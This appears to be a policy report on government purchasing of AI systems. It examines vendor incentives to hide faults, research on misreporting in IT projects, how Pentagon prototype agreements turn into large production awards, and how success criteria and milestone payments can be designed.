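| Never | $6.0 million | does not arise | $0 | $4.0 million | $16.0 million |
| When the chance of success is below one third | $8.1 million | $2.7 million | $0 | $5.5 million | $18.2 million |
| When the chance of success is below one half | $12.0 million | $6.0 million | $0 | $8.5 million | $16.5 million |

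A vendor with a one-third chance of success can expect a third of $8.1 million if it carries on, so the buyer has to pay it $2.7 million for a warning. But a vendor that made little effort can also collect the $2.7 million. To keep effort worthwhile, the buyer has to raise the reward for success, which is why average pay more than doubles when the buyer cancels every project it expects to lose money on. Of the three policies, the buyer does best when it lets some of those projects continue.

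The buyer may find it hard to keep its word. Once it hears that a project has a 40% chance of success, it would rather cancel, and the vendor knows this in advance. Levitt and Snyder show that a buyer that can't bind itself cancels every project with an expected loss. This may leave the buyer so badly off that it prefers not to ask for warnings at all. It could avoid this by fixing the payments in the contract and letting the vendor decide whether to cancel. A government may struggle to do either, since a legislature can withdraw the money whatever officials have promised, and paying a company for a cancelled project looks like a reward for failure.

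Warnings cost the buyer nothing extra if it does not use them to interfere with the project. Levitt and Snyder's example is a company that licenses an alternative technology when its own development looks likely to fail. An agency could similarly arrange for a second AI supplier, but the first vendor would have to be confident that it would keep its order if its system worked.

Levitt and Snyder's model is highly simplified and systematic data were lacking, so they could not test it directly and offer anecdotes instead. For instance, companies value independent auditors because auditors did not cause the problems they report and have no reason to hide them. But an auditor does have a reason to hide its own mistakes, such as failing to spot a fraud.

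### Bad news in software projects

Research on how people report on troubled IT projects is probably the closest available evidence on how vendors behave. CONFIRM, a travel reservation system developed by a joint venture of Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-a-Car and the technology company AMRIS, failed at a cost of $125 million. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, writes that several team members apparently knew about its technical problems but chose not to disclose them in time. According to Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, senior managers often take weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware of what has gone wrong in a project.

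In the most detailed study, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil, Smith and colleagues examined nine government projects in one US state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money by withdrawing its certification. They held 118 interviews with 95 people, including managers, technical staff, users, contractors and board members. They found misreporting in all but one project, even though the board had rated eight of the nine as in good order when the research began.

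Staff seldom needed to lie outright. On one project, they met their deadlines by cutting functions from each release without mentioning it. On another, they reported unfinished work as complete and moved it into new "phases" that were too small for the board to oversee. A third team submitted a training schedule it knew was impossible. The report included all the figures, but nobody marked them as a risk and the board did not notice. On a fourth project, managers reported delays without explaining them, and the agency paid half the vendor budget for 10% of the functions.

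When the board became suspicious, it asked more questions, some of them in public meetings. Staff thought the questioning was unfair or useless and told the board less, which made the board more suspicious. One manager said that public humiliation made agencies "start hiding things". In the one project without misreporting, staff and auditors had met and agreed on what the reports should contain.

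The board could stop projects and had trouble getting honest reports, as Levitt and Snyder's model would suggest. But many staff said they were avoiding pointless work and unfair treatment, motives unrelated to protecting an order. The researchers also chose the nine projects for variety, so finding misreporting in eight of them does not show how common it is in general.

Keil and colleagues cite earlier work that combined a simulation with the views of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers. It suggests that about 60% of status reports on high-risk projects are biased, with about 40% making the project look better than it is and 20% making it look worse. These estimates are based on opinion, and nobody checked the reports against the projects' true condition.

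Anandasivam and Premm's survey of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies gives some support to the simple model. People were more likely to bias their reports on large or important projects and on projects that lacked controls. They probably have more to lose on large or important projects, and weak controls make discovery less likely. Controls may work better when they give the overseer its own view of the project. The state board, whose scrutiny made reporting worse, relied heavily on asking project staff for information.

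In *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005) surveyed people who send status reports and, separately, people who receive them. Both groups associated better reporting with better project results. Honest reports may not be the cause, since people find it easier to be honest about a project that is going well. In a later survey of project managers, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith found that optimistic bias lowered the quality of reporting. The executive's power and the manager's trust in that executive also influenced misreporting.

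Experiments are better at isolating causes. Park tested parts of Smith and Keil's 2003 theory that an employee who notices a problem decides first whether someone ought to report it, then whether that is his or her own responsibility, and finally whether to report it. Park asked students to imagine that they were on a software team and had learned of a serious defect. Some read that an outside vendor was responsible for the faulty module, and others read that they were responsible for it themselves. Delivery was due in either one month or 12 months. The analysis covered 159 students.

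The students were more willing to report the defect when the vendor was at fault. An agency's own staff may therefore readily report bad news about a vendor's work, while the vendor's engineers have more reason to hesitate. Students who felt time was short were also more likely to think someone should report the problem. The effect was modest, but it fits the idea that people delay reporting bad news when the test is far away.

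Other experiments have varied what a person stands to lose and the chance that the news will come out anyway. *Reporting bad news about software projects* (Tan, Smith and colleagues, 2003) studied both the organisation's attitude to bad news and information asymmetry, meaning roughly whether the news would stay hidden if nobody reported it. These resemble q and d in the simple model. According to Park, a model with the same two factors explained 38% of the variation in people's willingness to report in a 2004 experiment. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) instead varied the harm that silence would do and the amount of wrongdoing involved, and its model explained 24%, so both models left most of the variation unexplained.

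Experiments that ask people what they would do are also a poor guide to what they do at work. In another of Park's studies, participants read that their boss disliked hearing about bugs and that the company had fired colleagues for reporting them, yet they rated their willingness to report a bug immediately at 5.55 out of 7 on average. Few real employees would be that willing, and Park acknowledges that the experiments measured intentions rather than behaviour.

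None of these studies compared vendors that had been promised an order with vendors that had not, so they can't show that early commitment makes vendors hide faults. Most of the misreporting Keil and colleagues describe was by state agencies to a state board, so their work is better evidence about officials than about vendors. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that senior executives often ignore bad news, which gives staff less reason to risk reporting it.

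The research applies most directly to what happens inside a vendor. The company risks its profits, while an engineer risks a job or a promotion. Managers learn about most faults from engineers, so if the engineers keep quiet, the managers may honestly tell the agency that they know of no serious problems. A larger penalty for hiding known faults would then do little good unless it led managers to ask their engineers harder questions.

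## How do prototype contracts turn into large purchases?

The Defense Department can pay a company to build a prototype and then, if it judges the prototype a success, give the same company a much larger order without inviting other bids. It does this through other transaction agreements (OTAs), the kind it signed with four AI companies in 2025. The larger order therefore depends on how success is defined and who judges it.

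### Who may use these agreements

In 1989, Congress allowed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to use other transactions for research. It later extended the authority to prototypes and to the whole department. The current rules for prototypes are in section 4022 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. The statute gives the authority to the secretaries of the military departments, the directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit (which buys commercial technology for the military), and any other official the Secretary of Defense designates.

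A prototype project must be directly relevant to the military's work. It can be a proof of concept, a demonstration that something is useful in operations, or a pilot of commercial technology for a defence purpose, so it does not have to produce a new machine. A chatbot already on sale would probably qualify if a military unit tried it on a new task.

The agreement must also meet one of four conditions:

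- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A company can count as "nontraditional" even if it is large and already sells to the government. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) classifies Microsoft as nontraditional, although the department obligated $1.7 billion to it through these agreements in four years. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, a company's total Pentagon revenue does not affect its status, according to *How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One Defense Bill Provision* (2026). Large AI companies can therefore probably meet the first condition fairly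 easily.

### How the department picks a vendor

Officials usually begin by publishing a problem and asking companies to propose solutions. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) lets officials choose almost any way for companies to present their solutions, including short papers, videos, live demonstrations and pitch events. They can then ask the most promising companies for full proposals. The department advises its staff not to prescribe a technical approach, since a company may know a better one.

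The law requires competition as far as practicable. Officials can award a follow-on order without competition only if they chose the prototype's maker competitively. But when they choose the maker, they are often comparing proposals and demonstrations, so the only competition a vendor faces may take place before anyone has tested its system on the military's own task.

The two sides then negotiate terms, including price, data rights and payment milestones. An agreements officer, who has special authority to sign these deals, is responsible for getting terms that protect the government. Standard contracts include many such terms by default, but an OTA starts with none.

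### What counts as success

The statute allows a follow-on award without competition if the participants "successfully completed" the prototype project, but it does not define those words or mention testing. The definition comes from Pentagon policy. According to DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University, an approving official has to state in writing that the work did at least one of three things:

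- It met the key technical goals of the project.
- It satisfied the success metrics in the agreement.
- It achieved a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies production.

Because a prototype needs to meet only one of these tests, it could miss its metrics and still qualify. The third test is the loosest, because officials can apply it to a result that nobody had set as a goal. This is sensible in that a prototype may turn out to be valuable for something other than its original task, but it also lets an official who wants to go ahead do so after disappointing results.

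The agreement must set out the conditions for successful completion. These can include subjective as well as objective measures, and the Department of Defense allows officials to update them when a project has several phases. Officials can judge success on practical grounds. For example, the Air Force declared a project to build software for its air operations centres successful after the team had developed and deployed four applications, and it made a follow-on award in May 2018. Deployment is reasonable evidence that a team can deliver software, but it would reveal little about an AI system's error rate.

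The buyer declares whether the prototype succeeded. In a rule on follow-on contracts, the Department of Defense (2022) explained that the agreements officer for the prototype gives this information to the contracting officer for the production order, who does not make the decision. Neither the statute nor the three tests require an independent tester to agree. Other rules may still require operational testing, because an OTA does not exempt a programme from the acquisition procedures that would otherwise apply.

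Where no independent test applies, officials whose reputations depend on a project and a vendor that wants the order have little reason to look for a serious fault before the declaration.

### Oracle America and the $950 million order

In 2017, the US Transportation Command wanted to move its old software applications to a commercial cloud. The Defense Innovation Unit combined this need with those of two other military organisations and published a single announcement. It received 21 short proposals, and officials judged each against the announcement rather than against the others. They invited five companies to demonstrate their products, and four did. One of them, REAN Cloud, won a six-month prototype agreement worth $2.4 million to move up to six applications.

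In August 2017, the Army, which managed the agreement, added the migration of whole groups of connected applications, called enclaves, and raised the total value to about $9 million. In November, the command concluded that REAN had met the requirements, even though the enclave work was still continuing. On 1 February 2018, the Army gave REAN a follow-on production agreement worth up to $950 million, which other parts of the department could also use.

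The ceiling was over 100 times the value of the enlarged prototype. It was also about eight times the government's cost estimate of $117 million, because other military organisations had shown interest. The first order committed the Army to buying a classified cloud environment, although REAN was not yet certified to work in one.

Oracle, which had not submitted a proposal, protested. In March, the department told the Army to limit REAN's work to the Transportation Command and cap it at $65 million. GAO, which audits agencies and also rules on bid protests, upheld the protest on two grounds in *Oracle America, Inc.* (2018).

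First, the prototype agreement lacked the provision for a follow-on order that the law required. The Army pointed out that its general solicitation had mentioned possible follow-on production. GAO replied that a solicitation is not a "transaction", so the agreement itself had to contain the provision.

Second, the prototype was not complete. The Army argued that REAN had finished the parts on which the production order was based. But the Army also said it had properly added the enclaves to the prototype, and GAO found that the Army therefore could not leave them out when deciding whether the prototype was finished.

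GAO recommended that the Army cancel the production agreement and then hold a competition, justify an award without one, or check whether it could lawfully use another OTA. GAO accepted that the original project was a genuine prototype and did not find that REAN's technology had failed. The decision concerned the Army's legal authority and is not evidence that a vendor hid faults, but it shows how quickly a small prototype can lead to a very large commitment.

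GAO could intervene only because Oracle challenged the use of the authority itself. GAO does not generally review how an agency chooses between companies for an OTA. A competitor that thinks officials picked the wrong system therefore has fewer ways to challenge the award than under a standard contract.

### How the rules changed after Oracle

Congress amended the law within three months of the decision. For consortia, which are groups of companies and research institutions under one umbrella agreement, the amendment allowed a follow-on award once a member had completed an individual prototype, even if other work under the agreement was unfinished.

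Pentagon policy goes further. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) advises that successful completion can occur before a prototype project ends, so the department can put one useful part into production while work on the rest continues. The Army made a similar argument in the Oracle case. But REAN, the company that received the Army's award, was not a consortium, and the statute still requires participants to have completed "the prototype project provided for in the transaction". A follow-on award for part of a single company's prototype could therefore still be open to challenge.

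The defence act for fiscal 2023 removed the requirement to announce a possible follow-on contract in the request for proposals. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) clarified that the prototype agreement itself still had to provide for one. Companies may now decide whether to compete for a small prototype without knowing that a large order could follow, which was one of Oracle's complaints.

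The same act changed who approves follow-on awards. Previously, an award above $500 million needed an under secretary's approval and 30 days' notice to Congress. Now one of several senior officials, including the acquisition chiefs of the military services, must find in writing that a follow-on above $100 million is essential to critical national security objectives. The official notifies Congress when using this authority, so Congress hears about more follow-on awards than before but no longer gets a month's warning of the largest ones.

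The act for fiscal 2025 lets the head of a contracting office approve a prototype worth between $100 million and $500 million, which previously required a more senior procurement executive. The act also defined follow-on production as work to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results of a successful prototype for continued or expanded use. This wording fits AI well, since an agency may want to continue a service or give it to more users without manufacturing anything.

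Another change in the 2025 act may have weakened the first ground of the Oracle decision. The law now permits "separate awards" of follow-on production with respect to a prototype agreement. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, says this clarifies that the department can split follow-on work among several contracts or agreements. The phrase could also be read to allow an award that the prototype agreement did not mention. DAU still tells officials that the original agreement must provide for the follow-on, and including a sentence about it is an easy way to avoid the dispute.

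| | At the time of the Oracle decision | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for the prototype | Required for a noncompetitive follow-on | Still required |
| Follow-on in the prototype agreement | Required | DAU still treats it as required, though the 2025 wording is less clear |
| Completion | GAO required the whole project, including additions | Pentagon policy allows one part to move ahead, and the statute allows this for consortium prototypes |

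Congress has also widened another route to production. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the act lets the department award follow-on production without competition for any commercial product or service that it first bought through a competitive general solicitation. Previously, the product or service had to be "innovative". Officials must still justify the award. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) notes that such awards can also be OTAs.

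Executive policy has moved in the same direction. On 6 March 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to use OTAs by default for programmes on its software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software quickly and updating it often. An executive order in April established a general preference for OTAs in defence buying. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) observes that these directives emphasise having companies bear as much of the cost of developing and testing new technology as possible. That saves public money, but if the department leaves testing to vendors, it will depend more on what they choose to report.

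### Speed and new suppliers, at the cost of oversight

Officials who spoke to GAO generally thought that OTAs saved time. One said that companies usually submitted proposals one to two months after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Space Force officials cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection process, partly by using oral presentations. But award times ranged from about one month to 16 months across the programmes GAO examined, and the Defense Department calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster. Negotiations can take longer when every term is open.

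The agreements also make it easier for companies without government accounting systems to take part. In four consortia that GAO examined, at least 80% of the members were nontraditional contractors, and they led roughly 50% to 60% of the projects. Officials on several weapons programmes said these companies had supplied specialised skills and parts that were critical to success.

About 94% of OTA spending from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor played a significant part, but the department doesn't know how much of that money those contractors received. Most of the main contractors on the 18 weapons programmes GAO studied were traditional ones, such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin.

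In return for this flexibility, the government gives up some protections unless its officials negotiate them back:

- **Costs.** Standard contracts often require companies to follow government accounting rules and justify their prices. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract.
- **Leaving.** The government can end a standard contract on its own, while the contractor generally cannot. Some OTAs let the company withdraw without the government's consent.
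- **Audits.** Agreements worth more than $5 million normally give GAO access to records, but the law limits this for companies with little history of government audits, and officials can waive it.
- **Public scrutiny.** The department can withhold companies' proposals and some technical information from freedom of information requests for five years.

Officials cannot tell whether a system works by applying the rules on cost, and a standard contract can also lack a useful performance test, as FEMA's did for its planning tool. An OTA might have been better in that case because officials could have negotiated a test from the start. But they would have needed the skill to do so, and one part of the department told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced staff.

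### What the spending records show

The department obligated over $18 billion through OTAs in fiscal 2024, compared with $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016. About $16 billion of the 2024 total was for prototypes and $2 billion for production. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, prototypes accounted for 90% of the money.

These figures do not establish that only about a tenth of prototypes reach production, because the $2 billion leaves out orders that the department placed under standard contracts after a successful prototype. The department has no systematic record of those orders. When officials compiled a list by hand for Congress, they reported 48 such contracts for fiscal 2023. GAO found that only seven fit that description and that most of the others were OTAs. Officials blamed a missing field in their data request.

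The department therefore cannot say how often its prototypes succeed or whether those that went into production worked well. GAO recommended that the department track the standard contracts systematically, and the department agreed.

Only two of the 18 weapons programmes, which GAO did not choose to be representative, planned to make direct follow-on awards. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts after more development and testing. Two intended to keep using prototype agreements, and four had no settled route to production, including a howitzer project that the Army had cancelled. Officials often wanted stronger protections for expensive weapons, and many of the prototypes were not ready for production.

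Officials said that a small software prototype can meet the conditions for a follow-on more easily than a large weapon can. GAO found that the department typically used production OTAs for software, IT systems and military versions of commercial products. AI systems usually belong to one of these groups, so they are probably more likely than missiles to move directly from prototype to production.

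One software example is a system for background checks on government staff and contractors. The department signed a prototype OTA in 2018 and planned to deploy the system fully in 2019, but it was repeatedly delayed. The responsible agency awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had obligated $324 million by April 2025. GAO had previously found that the agency lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate.

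### The Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted from a commercial product for the Army. It is meant to help soldiers understand their surroundings and find targets. Microsoft won the prototype work in 2018, and in March 2021 the Army awarded the company a 10-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion.

Before the Army awarded Microsoft the production contract, soldiers had tried successive prototypes in field exercises, and Microsoft had used their comments to improve the design. But the Army did not hold the main operational test until mid-2022, more than a year after the award.

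In April 2022, shortly before that test, the Pentagon's Inspector General reported in an audit that the Army had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance to determine whether enough soldiers found the headset useful. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

The test confirmed some of that concern. Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. On some firing ranges, they hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them than with their existing equipment. These problems were obvious once soldiers used the headset in realistic conditions, and soldiers had already complained about earlier versions. The Army's failure to set a standard in advance therefore explains more of this case than any concealment by Microsoft.

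Congress then refused most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets in fiscal 2023 and paid for an improved version instead. In 2025, the defence company Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft. The Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, according to GAO, and had reduced the scale of the programme and the value of the award. It also planned a new competition for the next headset, and in September 2025 it chose Anduril and Rivet to build prototypes.

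The contract's original ceiling of $21.9 billion did not commit the Army to spending that much. The Army could buy in batches, and Congress could withhold money for the next one. The Army had obligated only about 6% of the ceiling, but that was still $1.4 billion, a lot for a headset it then decided to replace. If the Army had required a minimum level of user acceptance before the production award, it might have made the same decision earlier and spent less.

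### Prototypes that did not lead straight to production

After signing vague early contracts, Maven's managers turned to small trials with several vendors. Running trials at the same time lets a buyer compare vendors, and if one performs badly, the order can go to a rival that has already shown its product. The buyer pays for some work it will not use, but that may cost far less than a large order for the wrong system.

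VA's trial of SoKat's software involved only one vendor, but VA stopped before production because the software added too little to its existing tools. A vendor's demonstration could not have settled whether VA should buy the software, since a tool can work as promised and still not be worth its extra cost.

In 2019 the Army signed a prototype other transaction agreement (OTA) for a longer-range howitzer, but later found that the new turret and barrel could not withstand repeated firing. It ended the project without moving to production. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology, not to the type of agreement. The prototype was expensive, but it revealed the fault before the Army placed a production order.

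### Writing a success criterion for an AI system

A useless system can meet a numerical target in the agreement if the target measures the wrong thing. Suppose the Army wants software that finds missile launchers in aerial images, and the agreement defines success as 95% accuracy. The test uses 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a launcher. A program that never reported a launcher would be right about the other 9,900 and pass with 99% accuracy.

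A better program might find 95 of the 100 launchers but also raise a false alarm on 495 of the remaining images. It would classify 9,500 images correctly, score 95%, and just pass. Analysts would have to check 590 alerts to find the 95 real launchers, so about five in six alerts would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alerts they have time to check.

| | Weak criterion | Measurable criterion |
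|---|---|---|
| Result | The system shows that AI can help analysts find launchers | It finds at least 90 of the 100 launchers, with no more than 200 false alarms |
| Images | The vendor chooses them | The Army picks recent images from the regions where it will use the system, and keeps them from the vendor |
| Users | The vendor's engineers | Ordinary analysts with standard training |
| Comparison | None | The same kind of analysts working without the system |
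| Version | A demonstration model | The version the Army would buy |
| Decision | The programme office is satisfied | Testers outside the programme office score the results, and the Army makes no follow-on award if the system misses the target |

The better program would fail the measurable criterion because it raises too many false alarms. The vendor could try to reduce them, or the Army could decide that missing a launcher is serious enough to allow more false alarms. The Army should make that choice before the final test, because officials can make almost any system pass if they change the criterion after seeing the results.

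Apollo Research proposes in a memo that production awards depend on meeting test results set in advance. The company sells evaluations of AI systems and could gain business from such a rule, but the rule would work equally well with government testers. The Army could write it into an OTA today, since the terms are negotiable. The Army would also have to give up the option of declaring success based on some other favourable result, because otherwise officials could still avoid the test.

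Strict criteria could rule out a useful product, because officials may not know at the start of a project what an AI system can do and may set the target too high. A vendor may also concentrate on the measured task and neglect others. The Army could reduce both problems by setting provisional targets for the early phases and fixing the final ones once it has some results, but before it tests the version it intends to buy.

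## Do milestone payments make vendors prove their results?

Even a strict success criterion does little for a buyer that has paid most of the price before the test. Milestone payments are meant to avoid this by releasing the money in stages, but a vendor has to prove its results only if the payments depend on results and someone other than the vendor checks them.

### Paying for costs, events or results

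When a government agrees to cover a vendor's costs, the vendor bills for its hours and materials, and the agency owes the money even if the system doesn't work. This can be reasonable for research that nobody can price in advance. A July 2026 revision of the US procurement rules made this arrangement harder for agencies to use by requiring written justification and the agency head's approval for contracts that are not fixed-price, according to National Law Review.

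Under a fixed-price contract, the agency can pay when an event occurs, such as a design review, or when the system reaches a measured level of performance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard federal procurement rules, allows both. Under FAR *Subpart 32.10* (2026), performance-based payments are advances against the contract price. The contract must define success in a way that officials can readily verify, and they may not count signing a contract or the passage of time as an event. They can advance up to 90% of the price and recover the money if the vendor defaults.

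These rules allow weak milestones. An event need not be critical to trigger a payment, and officials can confirm much more easily that a design review took place than that a system is accurate.

The rules also don't cover every AI purchase. The subpart applies only to noncommercial purchases, and DHS has told its staff to follow a revised text instead of the codified one. The FAR doesn't cover other transaction agreements (OTAs), in which the two sides negotiate payable milestones, including the payment for each and how strict its requirements are.

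"Software delivered" is a particularly weak milestone for AI. A vendor meets it by handing over the files or opening an account, even if the tool misreads a third of all forms. With ordinary software, delivery at least lets the buyer check that the promised functions exist, but an AI tool may have every function and still give too many wrong answers.

### Two ways to pay $10 million

Suppose the claims office buys its form-reading tool for $10 million and can choose between two payment schedules.

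| Payment due | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | $2 million (20%) | $1 million (10%) |
| Design review | $3 million (30%) | none |
| Delivery | $3.5 million (35%) | none |
| Good results on data the vendor has not seen | none | $1.5 million (15%) |
| **Total before the field trial** | **$8.5 million** | **$2.5 million** |
| Successful field trial | $1.5 million (15%) | $2.5 million (25%) |
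| Three months of satisfactory use | none | $5 million (50%) |

If the tool fails the field trial, the office will have spent $8.5 million under Schedule A and $2.5 million under Schedule B. The vendor could collect the $8.5 million without showing that the tool can read even one form. The FAR's 90% cap would not prevent this, although under either schedule the office would need some other legal basis for the payment at signing.

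Schedule B gives the vendor a stronger incentive to hide faults than Schedule A does. By the time of the trial, the vendor has done most of the work, and it stands to lose $7.5 million if the trial goes badly, compared with $1.5 million under Schedule A. Suppose it knows of a serious fault, has an even chance of losing the unpaid money if it discloses the fault, and faces a $5 million penalty if it is caught hiding it. In the disclosure model described earlier, hiding the fault is more profitable than disclosing it if the chance of discovery is below 12% under Schedule A, or below 30% under Schedule B.

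If the vendor runs the trial itself and the fault has a 20% chance of being discovered, the vendor would therefore disclose it under Schedule A and hide it under Schedule B. If independent testers had a 60% chance of finding the fault, the vendor would not gain by hiding it under either schedule. The office should choose Schedule B only if someone other than the vendor runs the trial. The office also has to define "satisfactory use", which could otherwise mean only that nobody complained.

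### When only the vendor can see its progress

Some stages of a project produce nothing an outsider can test, so the buyer has to rely on the vendor's reports. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had encountered false reports. Someone who had encountered one false report in a career would count toward that figure, so it doesn't show that most reports are false.

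In their model, a buyer funds a project that needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. For an AI system, the first might be a model that works in the laboratory, and the second a system that works in the agency's offices. Everyone can see the second breakthrough, but only the vendor knows whether it has made the first. The vendor has no money of its own and can secretly divert the buyer's funds, in which case the project makes no progress.

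If the project needed only one breakthrough, the buyer would do best to set a single deadline and offer a reward that shrinks over time. The best deadline is:

T = (1/λ) × ln((λΠ − c)/φ)

Here λ is the average number of breakthroughs a year when the vendor works, Π is the value of the project, c is its running cost per year, and φ is what the vendor gains per year by diverting the funds. If a breakthrough takes a year on average, Π is $10 million, c is $2 million and φ is $1 million, the deadline is ln 8, or about 2.1 years. The reward starts at $3.1 million and falls to $1 million at the deadline. The project has an 87.5% chance of success. A later deadline would raise that chance, but the buyer would have to offer larger rewards to keep the vendor working.

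A single deadline works badly when the project needs two breakthroughs. With three months left, a vendor that has made the first still has a 22% chance of making the second. A vendor that has made neither has less than a 3% chance of making both, so it gains more by diverting the remaining money. The buyer could threaten to cancel unless the vendor reports the first breakthrough by an earlier date, but a struggling vendor would falsely report it and keep collecting the funds.

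Green and Taylor propose a soft deadline instead. The buyer guarantees funding until a certain date, then asks whether the vendor has made the first of two breakthroughs. A vendor that reports the breakthrough gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish. Otherwise it goes on probation, during which the buyer may cancel at random at any time. If it reports the breakthrough during probation, it gets the same fixed time to finish. A vendor that is behind can admit it without facing certain cancellation, and it gains nothing by lying, because it would then have to make both breakthroughs in that short time.

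The vendor gets more time for its report, but the buyer pays the reward only when the project is complete. The buyer covers the running costs throughout. By this reasoning, a buyer should not pay a bonus for progress it cannot verify. Schedule A may include such a bonus at the design review.

The full scheme would be hard for governments to use, because officials can hardly cancel contracts at random. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a sponsor that cannot commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time. Green and Taylor also assume that the project is sound and that everyone can recognise success. With AI, success is harder to recognise, so a vendor may be able to misreport the end result as well.

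### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA has used fixed milestone payments with considerable success. In 2006, it used its own other transaction authority to begin paying companies to develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. According to GAO's *NASA* (2009), each milestone had success criteria, a fixed payment and a due date, and NASA paid only after reviewing the company's evidence.

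NASA's agreement with Rocketplane Kistler was worth up to $207 million and required the company to raise private money. By July 2007, the company had found $300 million of the $500 million it needed, and the deadline had passed. NASA terminated the agreement in October, having paid $32.1 million for completed milestones. About four months later, it awarded the remaining $170 million to Orbital Sciences. Officials could easily check the fundraising milestone because it depended only on whether the company had the money.

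SpaceX's agreement was worth $278 million, and its payment schedule resembled Schedule A. By June 2009, NASA had paid $234 million, or 84%, although SpaceX had not yet made a demonstration flight. About $176 million of that was for plans and reviews of requirements and designs, and $28 million was for two engine tests. NASA was to pay $5 million for each of the three demonstration flights.

SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013, both more than two years behind the schedules GAO reported in 2009. NASA also added $118 million to the fixed price of SpaceX's agreement. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's own history of the programme, reports that SpaceX still paid more of the cost than NASA did, at about $454 million to NASA's $396 million.

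NASA made little of SpaceX's payment depend on the flights, so the payment schedule alone can't explain the result. SpaceX also had its own money at stake and a chance to win a much larger order. In December 2008, NASA awarded it 12 cargo missions for about $1.6 billion, also before any demonstration flight. Alan Lindenmoyer, the programme's manager, later wrote that NASA should ideally wait for a demonstration before asking for bids, but that this would probably leave a gap of 18 to 24 months before the first operational mission.

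Most AI purchases lack some of the conditions that helped NASA. It is easy to see whether a spacecraft has reached the station, but a claims tool could misread one form in ten for months before anyone noticed. NASA could also call on more than 100 specialists to advise its small programme office and help judge milestones, whereas the agencies that GAO asked about AI buying were short of experts. Finally, NASA had to approve each vehicle against detailed technical requirements before it could approach the station. Few agencies have a comparable check before they start using an AI system.

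Large AI companies invest heavily in their own products, as SpaceX did. But they spend most of that money on general models they can sell to anyone, so they probably have less to lose if a model fails at one agency's task.

### Paying a vendor out of the savings

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced an agreement that pays only for results. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) describes an other transaction agreement worth up to $100 million in its first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that creates and funds technology companies. Red Cell covers all the upfront costs, and its companies receive a share of whatever their AI saves the department, or nothing if there are no savings.

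Red Cell's spokesperson said the companies get paid "if they can prove they saved the department money". Vincent does not report who will judge that proof. If the companies measure the savings themselves, the department will be paying for self-reported savings.

The spokesperson gave the hypothetical example of an AI "audit agent" that lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts. Suppose the Air Force cancels a contract worth $20 million a year and the vendor's share of the savings is 25%, or $5 million. If Air Force staff then spend $6 million a year correcting the agent's work, the true saving is $14 million and the vendor's share should be $3.5 million. The agent has saved nothing if the Air Force would have cancelled the contract anyway, which is quite possible because the department was already cutting contracts.

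A saving is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that misses half of all overcharges still saves the consultants' fees immediately, but the missed overcharges may not be discovered for years. The department could reduce these problems by having its own auditors agree a baseline before the work starts and check a sample of the agent's results afterwards.

### Does late payment shut out small firms?

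A vendor that is paid late must finance the work until then. Suppose the claims tool costs $8 million to build and test, nearly all of it spent before the field trial. Under Schedule B, the vendor has received only $2.5 million by then and must finance the other $5.5 million. If a start-up pays 20% a year for capital and needs it for nine months, that costs $825,000. If the government can borrow at 4%, it could finance the same sum for $165,000, so paying late adds $660,000 to the cost of financing the work.

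Two companies in NASA's programme had trouble funding their work. Rocketplane Kistler told NASA that investors would not commit money without a guaranteed order. SpaceHab, whose agreement provided technical help but no money, withdrew because it could not meet its milestones from its own funds. SpaceX was a young company at the time, and the large early payments probably helped it.

But late payment also discourages vendors that expect to fail. Suppose one vendor has a 90% chance of passing the field trial and another has a 40% chance, and that any tool that passes also gets through the three months of use. The table shows each vendor's average profit before financing costs.

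| | 90% chance of passing | 40% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | $1.85 million | $1.1 million |
| Schedule B | $1.25 million | loss of $2.5 million |

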